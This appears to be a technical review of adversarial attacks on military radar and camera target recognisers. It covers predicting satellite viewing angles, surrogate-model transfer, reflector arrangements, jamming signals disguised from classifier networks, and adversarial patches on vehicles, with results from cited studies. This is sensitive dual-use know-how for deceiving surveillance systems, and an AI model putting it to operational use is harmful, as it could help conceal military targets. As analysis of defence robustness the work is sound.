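Missile seekers, the sensors that guide a missile to its target, give the least warning. A missile flying at 250 m/s covers its last 10 km in 40 seconds. The attacker may know roughly where the launcher is, but the missile needn't fly straight from there. A seeker that uses SAR can't form a normal image of the area directly ahead, because points to the left and right of its path give matching echoes. The missile therefore has to approach at an angle and turn towards the target late, and the incidence angle changes as it dives.

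| Platform | Who chooses the approach | When the choice is final | What the attacker can work out beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | The operator, from the passes that the orbit allows | The orbit is known days ahead, but the choice of pass may come late | The angle for each possible pass |
| Crewed aircraft | Mission planners, within limits set by borders and air defences | Usually before take-off | Perhaps the likely side |
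| Drone | Its operator | During the flight | Very little |
| Missile seeker | Whoever plans the missile's route | At launch or later | Perhaps the launcher's general direction |

So it is reasonable to assume a known angle for one chosen satellite pass, and sometimes for an aircraft that has to keep its distance. The assumption is hard to defend for drones and missiles, which are the platforms that fly as close to their targets as the simulated radar does.

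### India's nuclear tests of 1998

People planned around satellite passes long before neural networks classified the images. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) recounts how US satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in India's north-western desert, in 1995. The US ambassador showed one of the images to the Indian government, which suspended the preparations. In May 1998, India carried out five tests at the same site, surprising US intelligence.

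Days later, AP's *CIA searching for answers behind its India-Nuclear failure* (1998) reported that the United States had two camera satellites and two radar satellites available, all in "easily predictable" orbits. US officials believed that the test team had stopped suspicious work whenever the satellites were overhead. Analysts quoted by The Independent also thought that India had used gaps in the coverage. An operator can shift a satellite's orbit to make it less predictable, but an Indian space official quoted in The Week's *How India outwitted US spy satellites* (1998) said that constant manoeuvres shorten a spy satellite's life.

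It is unclear how much the timing mattered. Best (1998) writes in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that US agencies checked the site regularly but not constantly. Burr (2013), introducing declassified documents on the earlier scare, writes that satellite images could have given early warning in 1998 but that nobody analysed them in time. Clark adds that India staged activity at a missile range more than a thousand miles away, and that US satellites were reportedly concentrating on that range. If so, the satellites' instructions mattered as well as their orbits, and those instructions could not have been calculated from the orbits.

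People who stop work during a pass need to know when the satellite will be in view, but not its direction, and a generous margin covers an error of several minutes. None of these accounts mentions anyone calculating a viewing angle. An attacker who sets out reflectors for one direction needs to predict that angle, because the vehicle stays in view and the attack has to work from the angle at which the radar images it.

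The 1995 images show how much the viewing angle can matter even to human interpreters. Burr's documents include messages from US officials who were puzzled that cables at the site seemed to change shape from one day to the next. The satellite may have photographed them from a different angle, but the government's own photo interpreters weren't sure. Someone on the ground who knew exactly when each picture would be taken might still not have known how the site would look in it.

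### More satellites

There are now far more than four satellites to keep track of. ICEYE (2026), a Finnish company that builds and operates radar satellites, says it had launched 76 by 7 July 2026. That total includes satellites dedicated to national customers and doesn't show how many still work. Lemeire and colleagues put ICEYE's fleet at 48 in June 2025, and that of the US operator Capella Space at seven. SatNews' *ICEYE Launches Three SAR Satellites Including MDA CHORUS X-Band Spacecraft* (2026) reports three more ICEYE satellites in December.

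In March, ICEYE's *Advancing sovereign intelligence from space* (2026) gave a total of 70 launches, eight of them that year, and said that production was rising to an average of one satellite a week. Together with the July count, this means ICEYE launched 14 satellites in just over six months, or about one a fortnight. The company wants to build two a week by late 2027, according to Ruitenberg's *ICEYE to double radar-satellite capacity by late 2027 as demand surges* (2026).

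Growth on this scale makes it much harder to hide in the gaps between passes. Suppose each satellite could image a given place once a day. Four evenly spaced satellites would leave gaps of six hours, and 40 would leave gaps of 36 minutes. But more satellites don't necessarily add new viewing angles. If all 40 had near-polar orbits, they would view the truck more often but still from the same four clusters of directions.

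Two satellites launched on 4 December for the Canadian company MDA Space are an extreme case of how little the viewing angle can vary. According to GeekRadar's *MDA CHORUS launches two radar satellites that see at different scales* (2026), one surveys a wide area and the other follows the same ground track to take a closer look. The second can therefore view a target from nearly the same angle as the first, but at a different frequency and in finer detail.

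Some radar satellites add variety because their orbits are tilted by only about 53° to the equator. At a latitude of 50°, such a satellite is near the northern or southern limit of its orbit and travels mostly east, so its sideways-looking radar views the truck from within about 22° of north or south. These directions fall in the gaps that near-polar satellites leave. Together, the two kinds of orbit give eight clusters of viewing directions, and the widest gap between neighbouring clusters is about 53°.

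The clusters spread out when a radar can steer its beam forwards or backwards, because it can then image the target before or after drawing level with it. In the earlier example of a satellite 550 km up, imaging the truck 100 km before drawing level with it would change the azimuth by about 16°. The operator can decide this shortly before the pass, and an attacker can't infer the decision from the public orbit.

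The effect on an attacker depends on how long the reflectors have to work. For one known pass, the angle is about as predictable as it was in 1998, apart from the steering. But if the truck stays in place for a week while several operators' satellites pass over, the same arrangement of reflectors has to work from many directions, because passes half an hour apart would leave hardly any time to rearrange them. Even though every pass is predictable, the attacker then faces much the same problem as Lemeire and colleagues' attacker, who doesn't know the angle at all.

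### The attacker's own mistakes

The viewing angle depends on the vehicle's orientation as well as the radar's position, and the attacker can get either wrong. Suppose the truck drives off, comes back and parks facing 10° further to the right. If the reflectors are fixed to the truck, the radar now views both from an azimuth 10° away from the planned one. If the reflectors stand on the ground, they still face the radar as planned, but they are out of place relative to the truck. A slope can change the incidence too. On ground that tilts 5° towards the radar, the incidence measured from the truck is 5° smaller than on flat ground.

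A slight tilt matters much less for a corner reflector than it would for the long scatterers in Peng and colleagues' 2022 simulations.

An experiment by Lemeire and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the exact orientation of corner reflectors matters. When they fixed the tilt of all four reflectors at a standard value and searched only for positions and compass directions, the fooling rate fell from 69.1% to 64.8%. It fell to 60.0% when they fixed the compass directions instead, and to 59.8% when they fixed both. They conclude that fine-tuning the angles is vital, but the attack kept most of its effect without it. However, the search chose positions to suit the fixed angles. A reflector that slips after the search has finished could lower the fooling rate more, and they didn't test that.

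An attacker may also mismeasure the truck's heading, because a large steel vehicle disturbs a nearby magnetic compass. The attacker could know the satellite's direction to within a degree or two but the truck's heading much less precisely.

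## What happens when the attacker does not know the recogniser?

An attacker who has predicted the viewing angle to within a degree still has to work out how the recogniser will label the image. Carol has the flight plan but no copy of the recogniser, so she can't calculate the label. She needs a surrogate, which is a stand-in model of her own, and has to hope that whatever fools it also fools the real recogniser.

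### Attacking a stand-in

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a surrogate as any model whose parameters the attacker can read. The attacker uses the surrogate to design the attack and never queries the real recogniser.

Carol would first collect labelled images of the vehicles that the real recogniser probably knows. She would then choose a network design and train it on those images. She would run an ordinary white-box attack on her own network, for example by searching for the reflector positions that raise its loss the most. Finally, she would set out the reflectors without testing them on the real recogniser.

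If she trains K surrogates, F₁ to F_K, she can look for the change δ that maximises their average loss:

(1/K) × the sum, over k = 1 to K, of L( Fₖ(x + δ), y ).

A change that exploits a quirk of one network raises only one of the K losses, so averaging them tends to favour changes that work on several networks. SAIPAS averages over viewing angles in the same way.

### Why networks share mistakes

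For a small change δ to the image, the real recogniser's loss rises by about

|g| · |δ| · cos θ,

where g is the gradient of its loss and θ is the angle between g and δ. A white-box attacker can point δ along g, which makes cos θ equal to 1. Carol can only point δ along her surrogate's gradient, so for her, cos θ measures how similar the two gradients are.

The surrogate and the target recogniser don't have to be very similar. The toy recogniser described earlier multiplied each of 16,384 pixels by plus or minus 0.01, and an attacker who changed every pixel by 0.02 in the right direction raised the total by 3.3. Suppose Carol's surrogate has the right sign for only 60% of the pixels. Her changes to the other 40% lower the total, so she gets a fifth of the full effect, or about 0.66. That is still about 25 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size.

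Networks that learn to separate the same classes using similar images tend to have similar gradients. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) makes it a condition of transfer that the surrogate and the real model perform the same task. If one feature of the images separates the classes easily, many networks will learn to use it, and a change that disturbs that feature can mislead them all.

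The ground around MSTAR's vehicles is such a feature. Li and colleagues replaced the vehicle, its shadow and the background with noise, in every combination, to measure how much each contributed to the score for the true class. The background's share ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks. Several networks used the ground's brightness relative to the vehicle, and the larger ones also used the ground's texture. Li and colleagues didn't test attacks, but a bright object on that ground would plausibly disturb all eight networks to different degrees.

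### Missing weights, architecture or data

An attacker who lacks only the weights can train a near copy of the recogniser, using the same design and images. The copy won't be exact, because training normally starts from random weights and uses the images in random order.

An attacker who also does not know the architecture has to guess it. Zhang and colleagues at RAND argue that anyone who learns that an image-recognition system exists can be fairly sure it uses a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, but would still not know many of the details. That guess is less safe now that researchers also use transformers, a different kind of network, on SAR images.

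Training data is harder to replace because radar images of military vehicles are expensive to collect and many collections are secret. The data also determines which classes the recogniser can output. A surrogate that separates ten military vehicles has learned different distinctions from a recogniser that separates forty vehicles, most of them civilian.

Studies often call an attack black-box when the attacker has all of this data. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods implicitly relied on the real model's training set and on knowing its number of classes. They conclude that the literature doesn't show how strong these attacks are. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes a surrogate method with even more generous assumptions, in which the attacker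 has part of the training or validation data and can also see the real model's predictions.

### Why repeated queries rarely suit a radar

A query attack needs no surrogate. The attacker changes the input slightly, sees how the real model's output changes, and uses many such trials to estimate which direction raises the loss. The attacker then moves the input in that direction and repeats the process. Score-based attacks need the probability of each class, while decision-based attacks need only the final label. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), a successful attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries.

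To query a radar in use, an attacker would have to rearrange the objects and wait for another pass each time. Even with a satellite overhead every 36 minutes, as in the earlier example of 40 satellites, 1,000 queries would take 25 days. The passes would come from different directions, so a change in the output might be due to the new angle rather than the new arrangement.

A truck's owner might try to infer the recogniser's output from what the enemy does next. But if nobody attacks the truck, the recogniser may have mislabelled it, or the enemy may have had a better target. One ambiguous clue every few days is not nearly enough for a method that needs hundreds of clear answers.

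Query methods become practical if the attacker captures or buys a copy of the recogniser. Even if the attacker cannot read its weights, they can feed it simulated images in a laboratory and read the scores, which are all that SAIPAS's search needs.

### RAND's experiment with photographs

In an experiment from around 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested how much each missing piece of information matters. They used CIFAR-10, a set of about 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object. Their recogniser was a small convolutional network that labelled 73% of clean images correctly, and their attack was the fast gradient sign method.

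| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser itself, with its weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

These figures are falls in accuracy, not fooling rates. If every image the recogniser classified correctly after the attack had also been classified correctly before it, the first row would correspond to a fooling rate of 89% and the last to 75%. So an attacker with neither the data nor the architecture still achieved most of the effect. The one-point difference between having only the data and having only the architecture is too small to show which matters more, especially as the report gives a single figure for each case.

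The experiment made guessing easy in two ways. First, the attacker's guess at the architecture was wrong but probably close to the truth. The report's main text gives the recogniser 64 hidden layers and the surrogate 32, but a note describes the recogniser as a simple three-layer network, so the figures may refer to the number of filters in a layer. Second, the attacker's "own" images seem to have been much like the recogniser's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the surrogate ended up very similar to the recogniser because CIFAR-10 is so uniform.

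Blurring the surrogate's training images to imitate a different sensor or resolution hardly weakened the attack, which left the recogniser with 20% accuracy instead of 18%.

The report doesn't state how much the attack could change each pixel, and it gives no result for random changes of the same size. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the 55-point fall came from transfer rather than from degrading very small images.

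An experiment on a small set of photographs can show that attacks still transfer when the attacker lacks several pieces of information, as long as both sides draw on similar images. It doesn't test how easily an attacker could obtain such images from someone else's radar. Anyone can photograph a truck, and a blurred photograph still has the same outline and shading. But a radar with a different frequency or imaging method, or a simulator with the wrong material properties, can change which parts of the truck appear bright. Zhang and colleagues present their experiment as an illustration and recommend that the US Department of Defense run similar tests on its own models.

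### Five networks trained on MSTAR

Lemeire and colleagues tested whether arrangements of reflectors found by SAIPAS would transfer between networks. They used one network designed for SAR, AConvNet, and four designed for photographs: AlexNet, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50. Each served in turn as the surrogate and as the recogniser under attack. The attacker lacked Bob's copy of the recogniser and, without Carol's flight plan, didn't know the viewing angle.

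Arrangements designed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, but AConvNet itself only 69.1% of the time. Arrangements designed on other surrogates were less effective against a different network. MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker used.

An attack can do better on a network it wasn't designed for if that network is easier to fool in general. This may well be true of AlexNet, which was much easier to fool than MobileNetV2 in Peng and colleagues' 2022 experiments with a single scatterer. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since AlexNet had the highest of the five networks in Lemeire and colleagues' tests (99.7%) and MobileNetV2 the lowest (98.8%).

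How much of the 76.9% is transfer depends on how often randomly placed reflectors fool AlexNet. They fooled AConvNet 7.4% of the time, but Lemeire and colleagues don't give the figure for AlexNet. If it were 30%, the carefully chosen positions would account for much less of the result than if it were also 7.4%.

The attacker in these tests also knows a lot about how the recogniser was trained. All five networks were trained on MSTAR, with the same kinds of random shifts, rotations and noise added. The images used to design and score the attack include some of the recognisers' training images. So the tests cover an attacker who has the wrong architecture and weights but suitable data, much like the attacker in the third row of RAND's table.

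### An attacker who has only simulated images

In their 2024 paper, Peng and colleagues studied an attacker who has no real radar images. The attacker owns the vehicles, simulates radar images of them, and uses those images both to train a surrogate and to calculate the attack. The recogniser learns only from real images. Peng and colleagues call this the synthetic-to-measured setting, "measured" being the usual word for images from a real radar.

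They used SAMPLE, a US Air Force Research Laboratory data set that pairs 1,345 real images of ten military vehicles with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same directions. It covers azimuths from 10° to 80° and elevations from 14° to 17°. They trained eleven recognisers on the real images and attacked them digitally, changing each pixel by up to 16 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Random changes within that limit fooled the recognisers less than 0.2% of the time on average, so almost all of the effect in these tests comes from the design of the attack.

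The surrogates learned the simulated images almost perfectly but did badly on real ones. ResNet-18 labelled 66.5% of the real images correctly, ResNet-34 58.3%, and ConvNeXt, a more recent design, 45.6%.

A projected gradient descent attack calculated on a ResNet-18 using real images fooled that network 99.6% of the time and the ten other networks 51.9% of the time on average. When the ResNet-18 was trained on simulated images and the attack was calculated from simulated images too, the average fell to 25.0%. That attack fooled the ResNet-18 trained on real images only 19.9% of the time, even though the two networks had the same architecture. In RAND's experiment, by contrast, an attacker with the right architecture but the wrong data lost only seven of 65 points.

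That contrast suggests that data matters far more for radar than the results on photographs implied. However, the attacker who relies on simulation has two disadvantages: the surrogate is trained on simulated images, and the attack is calculated on a simulated twin of the target image. Calculating the attack on the real image with a simulation-trained surrogate would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report that test.

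### The Transferability Estimation Attack

Peng and colleagues then tried to improve the surrogate without using any real images. Ideally, the attacker would adjust it until its gradient on a simulated image pointed the same way as the real recogniser's gradient on the matching real image. The attacker can't calculate the second gradient, so their Transferability Estimation Attack (TEA) uses two substitutes:

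D = cos( ∇L\*(x + n), ∇L\*(x) ),

M = cos( ∇L\*(x), ∇L(x) ).

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, x is a simulated image, n is random noise, L is the original surrogate's loss and L\* is the adjusted surrogate's loss. A high D means that noise barely changes the direction of the attack, so that direction may also suit the real image. But a network whose gradient always pointed the same way would also have a high D, even if that direction were useless. M prevents this by keeping the adjusted surrogate close to the original, whose gradient Peng and colleagues assume already overlaps slightly with the real recogniser's. When they checked, the overlap was positive for most pairs of images.

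TEA first trains the surrogate for another 20 rounds, rewarding correct labels and a high D. It then changes two features of the network's design, trying 50 combinations of settings to maximise the average of D and M. One change smooths the activation function, the rule that sets what each unit passes on, so that gradients vary less abruptly. The other applies to networks with shortcuts around some layers, and weakens some of those layers. The attacker can then use the surrogate with almost any existing attack.

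The estimate tracked actual success well. Its correlation with the average success rate was 0.85 across a hundred random settings of ResNet-18's design, and 0.94 once the network had been through the first stage. Peng and colleagues chose their settings using rules based only on simulated images. One value that they tested but didn't adopt would have raised the average success rate to 56.3%, so they didn't simply pick the settings with the best result.

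| Surrogate | Real images | Simulated images | Simulated images, with TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.6% | 17.6% | 46.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 53.4% | 39.0% | 52.7% |

TEA almost makes up for the missing real data when the attacker uses projected gradient descent, but that is a weak attack to use for the comparison because attackers with real images also have better methods. One such method smooths the gradient so that the attack tolerates small shifts of the image. With a ResNet-18 surrogate, it succeeded 78.7% of the time using real images, 42.5% using simulated images, and 56.2% using simulated images and TEA. With this method, TEA recovered a little over a third of the success rate lost by not having real data.

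A surrogate can be useful for attacks even if it recognises real images poorly. Adding noise to ResNet-18's simulated training images raised its accuracy on real images from 66.5% to 90.9% but lowered its attack success rate from 25.0% to 17.6%. After both stages of TEA, attacks succeeded about 45% of the time in repeated trials, although the surrogate labelled only 46.8% of real images correctly. An attacker who used a few real images to choose the most accurate surrogate could therefore end up with one whose attacks succeed less often.

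Nearly all of these results are for digital attacks. In a small test on 100 images and four recognisers, three simulated scatterers fooled the recognisers 26.3% of the time, and 35.3% with TEA. The same method fooled eight networks 87.2% of the time in Peng and colleagues' 2022 paper, where the attacker had the recogniser and the exact image. The gap is large, but it is only a rough guide because the images and networks differ. Even the attacker in the small test had a simulated image from the correct viewing angle.

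### Transfer to transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and calculates how much each patch should influence the others, a process called attention. Convolutional networks process images differently, so an attack designed on one type of network might not work against the other.

*MAS-PD* (2025) presents an attack built for transformers and tested on MSTAR. The attack skips the part of the gradient that runs through the attention calculation. It also carries some of each step's direction into the next, so that the search is less likely to get stuck, and ignores a random selection of patches at each step. Its average success rate was 68.8% against transformers and 67.1% against convolutional networks. The four traditional attacks used for comparison averaged no more than 50% and less than 40% respectively, but the gap might have been smaller against newer methods.

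Peng and colleagues' eleven recognisers included two transformers, ViT and Swin. With real images and a ResNet-18 surrogate, Swin was the hardest to fool, at 28.6%, while ViT was among the easiest, at 60.5%. With simulated images and TEA, both were among the three easiest, at 64.2% for Swin and 62.0% for ViT. MobileNetV2 went from slightly easier to fool than average to the hardest of all. Resistance to transfer depends on the surrogate as well as on the recogniser, so neither a transformer nor MobileNetV2 is reliably safe.

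Results on non-radar images vary even more. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), attacks designed on a transformer fooled a convolutional network far more often than the reverse. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that, on medical images, attacks transferred between transformers succeeded 91% to 93% of the time, and those transferred between convolutional networks 72% to 82%.

By contrast, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) found little transfer between networks that compare two overhead images and map what has changed. Attacks succeeded 88.1% of the time on the network they were designed for but only 4.4% on others. The highest rate between two different networks was 26.6%, and those two shared an encoder, the part that turns an image into features. The study used projected gradient descent without any method for improving transfer,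 so other attacks may transfer more often. Still, attacks that transfer easily between networks on MSTAR may not do so on other tasks.

### Does MSTAR overstate transfer?

When the surrogate and the recogniser are both trained on MSTAR, they share the radar, the list of classes, the individual vehicles and the ground where those vehicles stood. A real attacker's surrogate would probably have much less in common with the recogniser. The shared ground is probably what most exaggerates how well attacks transfer, because it helps both networks recognise the vehicles and would be different anywhere else.

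Shaya's experiments show how much that help depends on the terrain. On ATRNet-STAR, the newer set of civilian vehicles, a network that saw only the background scored 75.6% on the terrain it had trained on and 6.9% on new terrain. If a reflector beside a truck works by disturbing what both networks learned about one field, it may do little to fool a recogniser trained on images of the truck somewhere else.

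Newer networks have the same problem. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, which its designers first trained on about 180,000 SAR images to learn general features of radar. It scored 79.2% on MSTAR images with the vehicle removed, about six points more than a network first trained on photographs. The two did equally well on complete images, so the usual accuracy test doesn't reveal the difference.

Peng and colleagues found more direct evidence that shared data helps attackers. In their main tests, they trained every recogniser on all the real images, including the ones under attack, and did the same for the surrogates of attackers with real data. Attacks transferred less well when they instead trained the surrogates and recognisers on independently chosen random selections of 70% of the available images. Such selections still overlap heavily and show the same vehicles in the same places. Peng and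 colleagues add that mismatches between the two sides' training data also affect existing experiments on MSTAR, perhaps because SAR data sets are so small.

These tests probably overstate how well a given attack would transfer to an unfamiliar recogniser, but by how much is unknown. The fall from 51.9% to 25.0% with simulated images includes the effect of simulation errors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of shared ground. There is also reason to expect better attacks, since SAIPAS has no feature designed to improve transfer, and TEA nearly doubled ResNet-18's success rate in the simulated setting.

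ATRNet-STAR would allow a cleaner test. A researcher could train a recogniser on vehicles in the urban scene, then train two surrogates using equal numbers of images from the same radar. One surrogate would learn from other images of the urban scene, and the other from images of the same vehicles parked on sandstone. If attacks made with the first surrogate transferred to the recogniser much better, the difference would be mainly due to the shared surroundings. Repeating the test with surrogates trained on images from a different frequency band would show how much the sensor matters.

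Shared data could also mislead Carol. If she trains five surrogates on her own images, all five may learn the same peculiarities of those images. An arrangement that fools all five might depend on those peculiarities, which the real recogniser might never have learned.

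## Which unknowns matter for other radars and for cameras?

Nearly all the attacks so far targeted radars that form an image before a recogniser labels it. Other radars pass the returning signal to the recogniser in a much rawer form, and a lot of overhead surveillance uses cameras. An attacker can know everything about either kind of recogniser and still fail because of other unknowns.

### Recognising a target from a range profile

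A high-resolution range profile is a list of echo strengths sorted by distance. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) defines it as the projection of a target's scattering centres onto the radar's line of sight. With a bandwidth of 500 MHz, each entry in the list, called a range cell, covers 30 cm. A 12 m aircraft flying straight at the radar therefore fills about 40 cells, and the recogniser uses those 40 numbers to identify it.

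According to *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), range profiles avoid the long collection of pulses that SAR needs, which suits radars that have to identify targets quickly. But everything at the same distance falls into the same cell. If the two wingtips of an oncoming aircraft are equally far from the radar, the profile shows only the sum of their echoes.

That sum is extremely sensitive to angle. Suppose the wingtips are 10 m apart and the wavelength is 3 cm. A turn of 0.04° brings one wingtip about 7.5 mm closer than the other, enough for echoes that had reinforced each other to cancel. A turn of 2° moves the wingtips into different range cells. *HRRP feature extraction and recognition method of radar ground target* (2019) also notes that a target's profile changes dramatically within a small angle. In a SAR image with 30 cm pixels, the wingtips would be in separate pixels, so their echoes couldn't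 interfere in this way.

### Timing, phase and noise

An attacker who uses reflectors against a SAR has to work out which pixel each bright spot will land in. The reflector itself needs no clock, because the radar's own pulse triggers its echo. An attacker who transmits a signal does need one. If x[n] is sample n of the target's echo and δ is the attacker's signal, the radar receives

r[n] = x[n] + δ[n − τ] · e^(jφ) + w[n].

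Here τ is the delay between the attacker's signal and the echo, φ is the difference between the phase the attacker planned and the phase that arrives, and w is noise.

With 30 cm range cells, a signal that arrives 2 nanoseconds late appears one cell too far away. Matching phase requires even more precise timing. At a wavelength of 3 cm, an error of 1.5 cm in the path from the transmitter to the radar, or 0.05 nanoseconds of travel time, makes signals cancel instead of reinforcing each other. Noise matters because it can mask a weak signal, and the attacker can't measure it from outside the receiver.

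A Chinese review, *雷达像智能识别对抗研究进展*, divides attacks on range profiles into those that alter every cell and those that alter only chosen ones. Altering only chosen cells takes less energy, but in the field the attacker would have to time the signal to the nearest cell.

*Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based radar range profile target recognition* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents perturbations calculated for one profile and universal perturbations meant to work on many, each in targeted and untargeted versions. A universal perturbation is the more plausible threat because a real profile can change after a turn of 0.04°.

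*Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks* (Shen, Chen and Zhong, 2026) tests a small network on 6,000 measured samples from three types of air target. It uses two gradient attacks with full access to the network and one transfer attack without that access. Gradient attacks of this kind are digital, so they don't address how an attacker would deliver the signal.

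### Four shapes seen from many directions

The received signal can also be changed in radars that form images. Goodwin's team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory studied this in 2018 with 715 simulated objects: cylinders, cones, cylinders with domed ends, and hourglass shapes. They simulated 1,000 SAR images of each object, varying its orientation, the radar's height and distance, and the background noise. To train some networks to resist attack, they altered the signal before the computer turned it into an image.

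Their basic network identified 89.6% of the shapes correctly. It did best when the radar viewed an object from the front and worse towards the rear, where the flat base of a cone looks much like the end of a cylinder. From the side, the echo is mostly a mirror-like flash that carries little information about shape, and the team suggest that small variations in the signal can then cause mistakes. An attacker who can predict the viewing angle may therefore be able to predict when the recogniser's confidence will be lowest.

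The team measured how large a change was needed to fool each network, relative to the size of the whole image. The average was 2.0% for the basic network, and none of their five other training methods raised it above 2.24%. But they measured this on finished images, so we can't tell from it how small a change to the signal would have been enough. They also acknowledge that a slight change spread across the whole signal may not match any feature that someone could add to an object, such as a bolt, a groove or an antenna.

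Goodwin's team describe a case where the attacker may know the training data better than the defender does. The defender trains a missile-defence radar to recognise the attacker's missiles partly on data from the attacker's test flights. The attacker decides what the radar sees on those flights, and so knows much of the data and could even plant misleading examples.

### When the attacker's signal is out of step

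Guesmi and Alouani (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the radar's timing. They spent three months recording echoes from cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams with a short-range radar that sends very brief pulses. A small network classified the raw echoes with 99.3% accuracy. Their attacker knows the network's design and weights and broadcasts radio noise at the radar, but doesn't know when the radar starts to transmit or receive. They simulated the broadcast by adding the noise to the recorded echoes in software.

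When the noise was perfectly in step with the echo, projected gradient descent succeeded 87% of the time under a tight limit on the noise. With random delays, it succeeded 1% of the time. Every wrong label counted as a success, including the 0.7% that the network got wrong anyway, so the attack added almost no errors when the delays were random.

The radar's sampling rate helps to explain the collapse. The radar takes a sample every 0.13 nanoseconds, and one full wave at the middle of its frequency band lasts about 0.29 nanoseconds. A delay of a single sample therefore shifts the noise by nearly half a wave from where the attacker wanted it. An error of 4 cm in the attacker's distance from the radar would cause the same shift.

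Guesmi and Alouani's remedy was to include random delays in the search, much as expectation over transformation includes random views. They also looked for one pattern that works on most echoes, because an attacker can't calculate a new one for each echo in time. The final pattern has to satisfy

F( x + shift(δ, k) ) ≠ y, for most echoes x and any delay k.

A version restricted to the radar's own frequency band, so that a filter couldn't remove it, succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 87% for the original. But it needed a noise limit 25 times higher. In effect, the attacker made up for not knowing the echo or its timing by transmitting much more strongly.

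Some of the effect at such levels comes from noise of any kind. In a separate comparison at a lower limit, the designed noise succeeded more than 54% of the time, compared with 17% for random noise. Knowing the recogniser therefore helped a great deal, even when the attacker didn't know the timing.

### Disguising a jamming signal

A jammer can record a radar's pulse and send back delayed copies, which appear on the radar as extra targets. Some radars use a neural network to identify the type of jamming. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) attack such networks with their Segmented Spatio-Temporal Attack. The network classifies jamming into ten types, so a successful attack makes the radar misidentify the type of jamming rather than a vehicle.

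Their attacker can send and receive signals as well as the radar can and knows the format of the data that the network takes in. The attacker doesn't have the network and has to calculate the change on a surrogate, Fₛ, by maximising

the average, over random distortions T, of L( Fₛ( T(x + δ) ), y ), with no value of δ larger than ε.

The distortions represent what might happen to the signal between the jammer and the recogniser. At each of 20 steps, the method makes ten distorted copies of the signal. It cuts each copy into three pieces at random points and shifts each piece slightly in time. Then it either adds noise to the piece or rotates its phase by a random angle, with equal probability, and rejoins the pieces. It averages the gradients from the ten copies, adds some of the direction of earlier steps, and uses the result to change the signal.

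Xing and colleagues tested the method on four convolutional networks, three recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step, and two transformers. Each of the nine served as the surrogate against the other eight, for 72 pairs. The attack succeeded 67.01% of the time on average, compared with 56.65% for the best of eight existing methods, all designed for images. All nine networks seem to have learned from the same simulated signals, so the tests probably overstate transfer in the same way as tests on MSTAR.

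Most of the gain seems to come from cutting the signal into pieces, which is unrealistic because a real path from jammer to radar would delay the whole signal by one amount and rotate its phase by one angle. When Xing and colleagues applied the distortions to the whole signal, the average success rate was only 47.26%, below the best existing method. Cutting the signal into three pieces raised the rate to 67.46% in the same set of tests. Leaving out the time shifts but keeping the other distortions lowered the rate by only about two points. Cutting appears to help mainly by stopping the attack from relying on long patterns that only the surrogate has learned.

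Xing and colleagues also report that their attack still succeeded 100% of the time under shifts of up to 30 samples and phase rotations of any size, whereas the success rate of older methods fell to about 72% in some cases. They tested only 256 altered signals that already worked, so the 100% means that none of these stopped working.

Even the older methods worked far better here than the short-range radar attack did. Guesmi and Alouani's noise has to line up with an echo from somebody else's car, but Xing and colleagues' attacker transmits the jamming and the change to it as one signal, so any delay affects both equally and they stay aligned. For this attacker, the recogniser's design is the bigger unknown. Attacks calculated on convolutional networks succeeded 76.9% of the time against recurrent networks but 52.7% against transformers, and those calculated on recurrent networks succeeded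 only 42.6% against transformers.

All of these results come from simulation. Calculating one altered signal took 0.8 seconds, about 40,000 times as long as the radar's 20-microsecond pulse, so a real attacker would have to prepare signals in advance, which requires knowing what pulse the radar will send. Xing and colleagues note that their distortions leave out the frequency spread caused by fast movement and copies of the signal that reflect off the terrain. They also show that the altered jamming still produces its false targets at full strength after the receiver's standard filter, though the background rose by 5.8 decibels, almost a fourfold increase in power. They consider this rise tolerable, but they argue from detection theory, not from a test with a detector.

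### A Jeep, a drone and a known recogniser

Camera research has gone further than radar research in that several groups have tested their attacks outdoors. *CBA* (2023) still describes physical attacks on overhead detection as scarce, but the existing trials test whether attacks work under real conditions, which the radar simulations can't do.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND gave their attacker full knowledge of three detectors, each trained on a different set of images. They designed printed patches to withstand changes in scale. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three detectors.

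They then attached patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, at heights of up to 400 feet, as it drove around in the high desert. None of the detectors had a "Jeep" class, and one often labeled it a building, but without patches all three put a box in the right place in most frames. The patches sometimes made the detectors split the Jeep into two objects, but they stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve their pattern.

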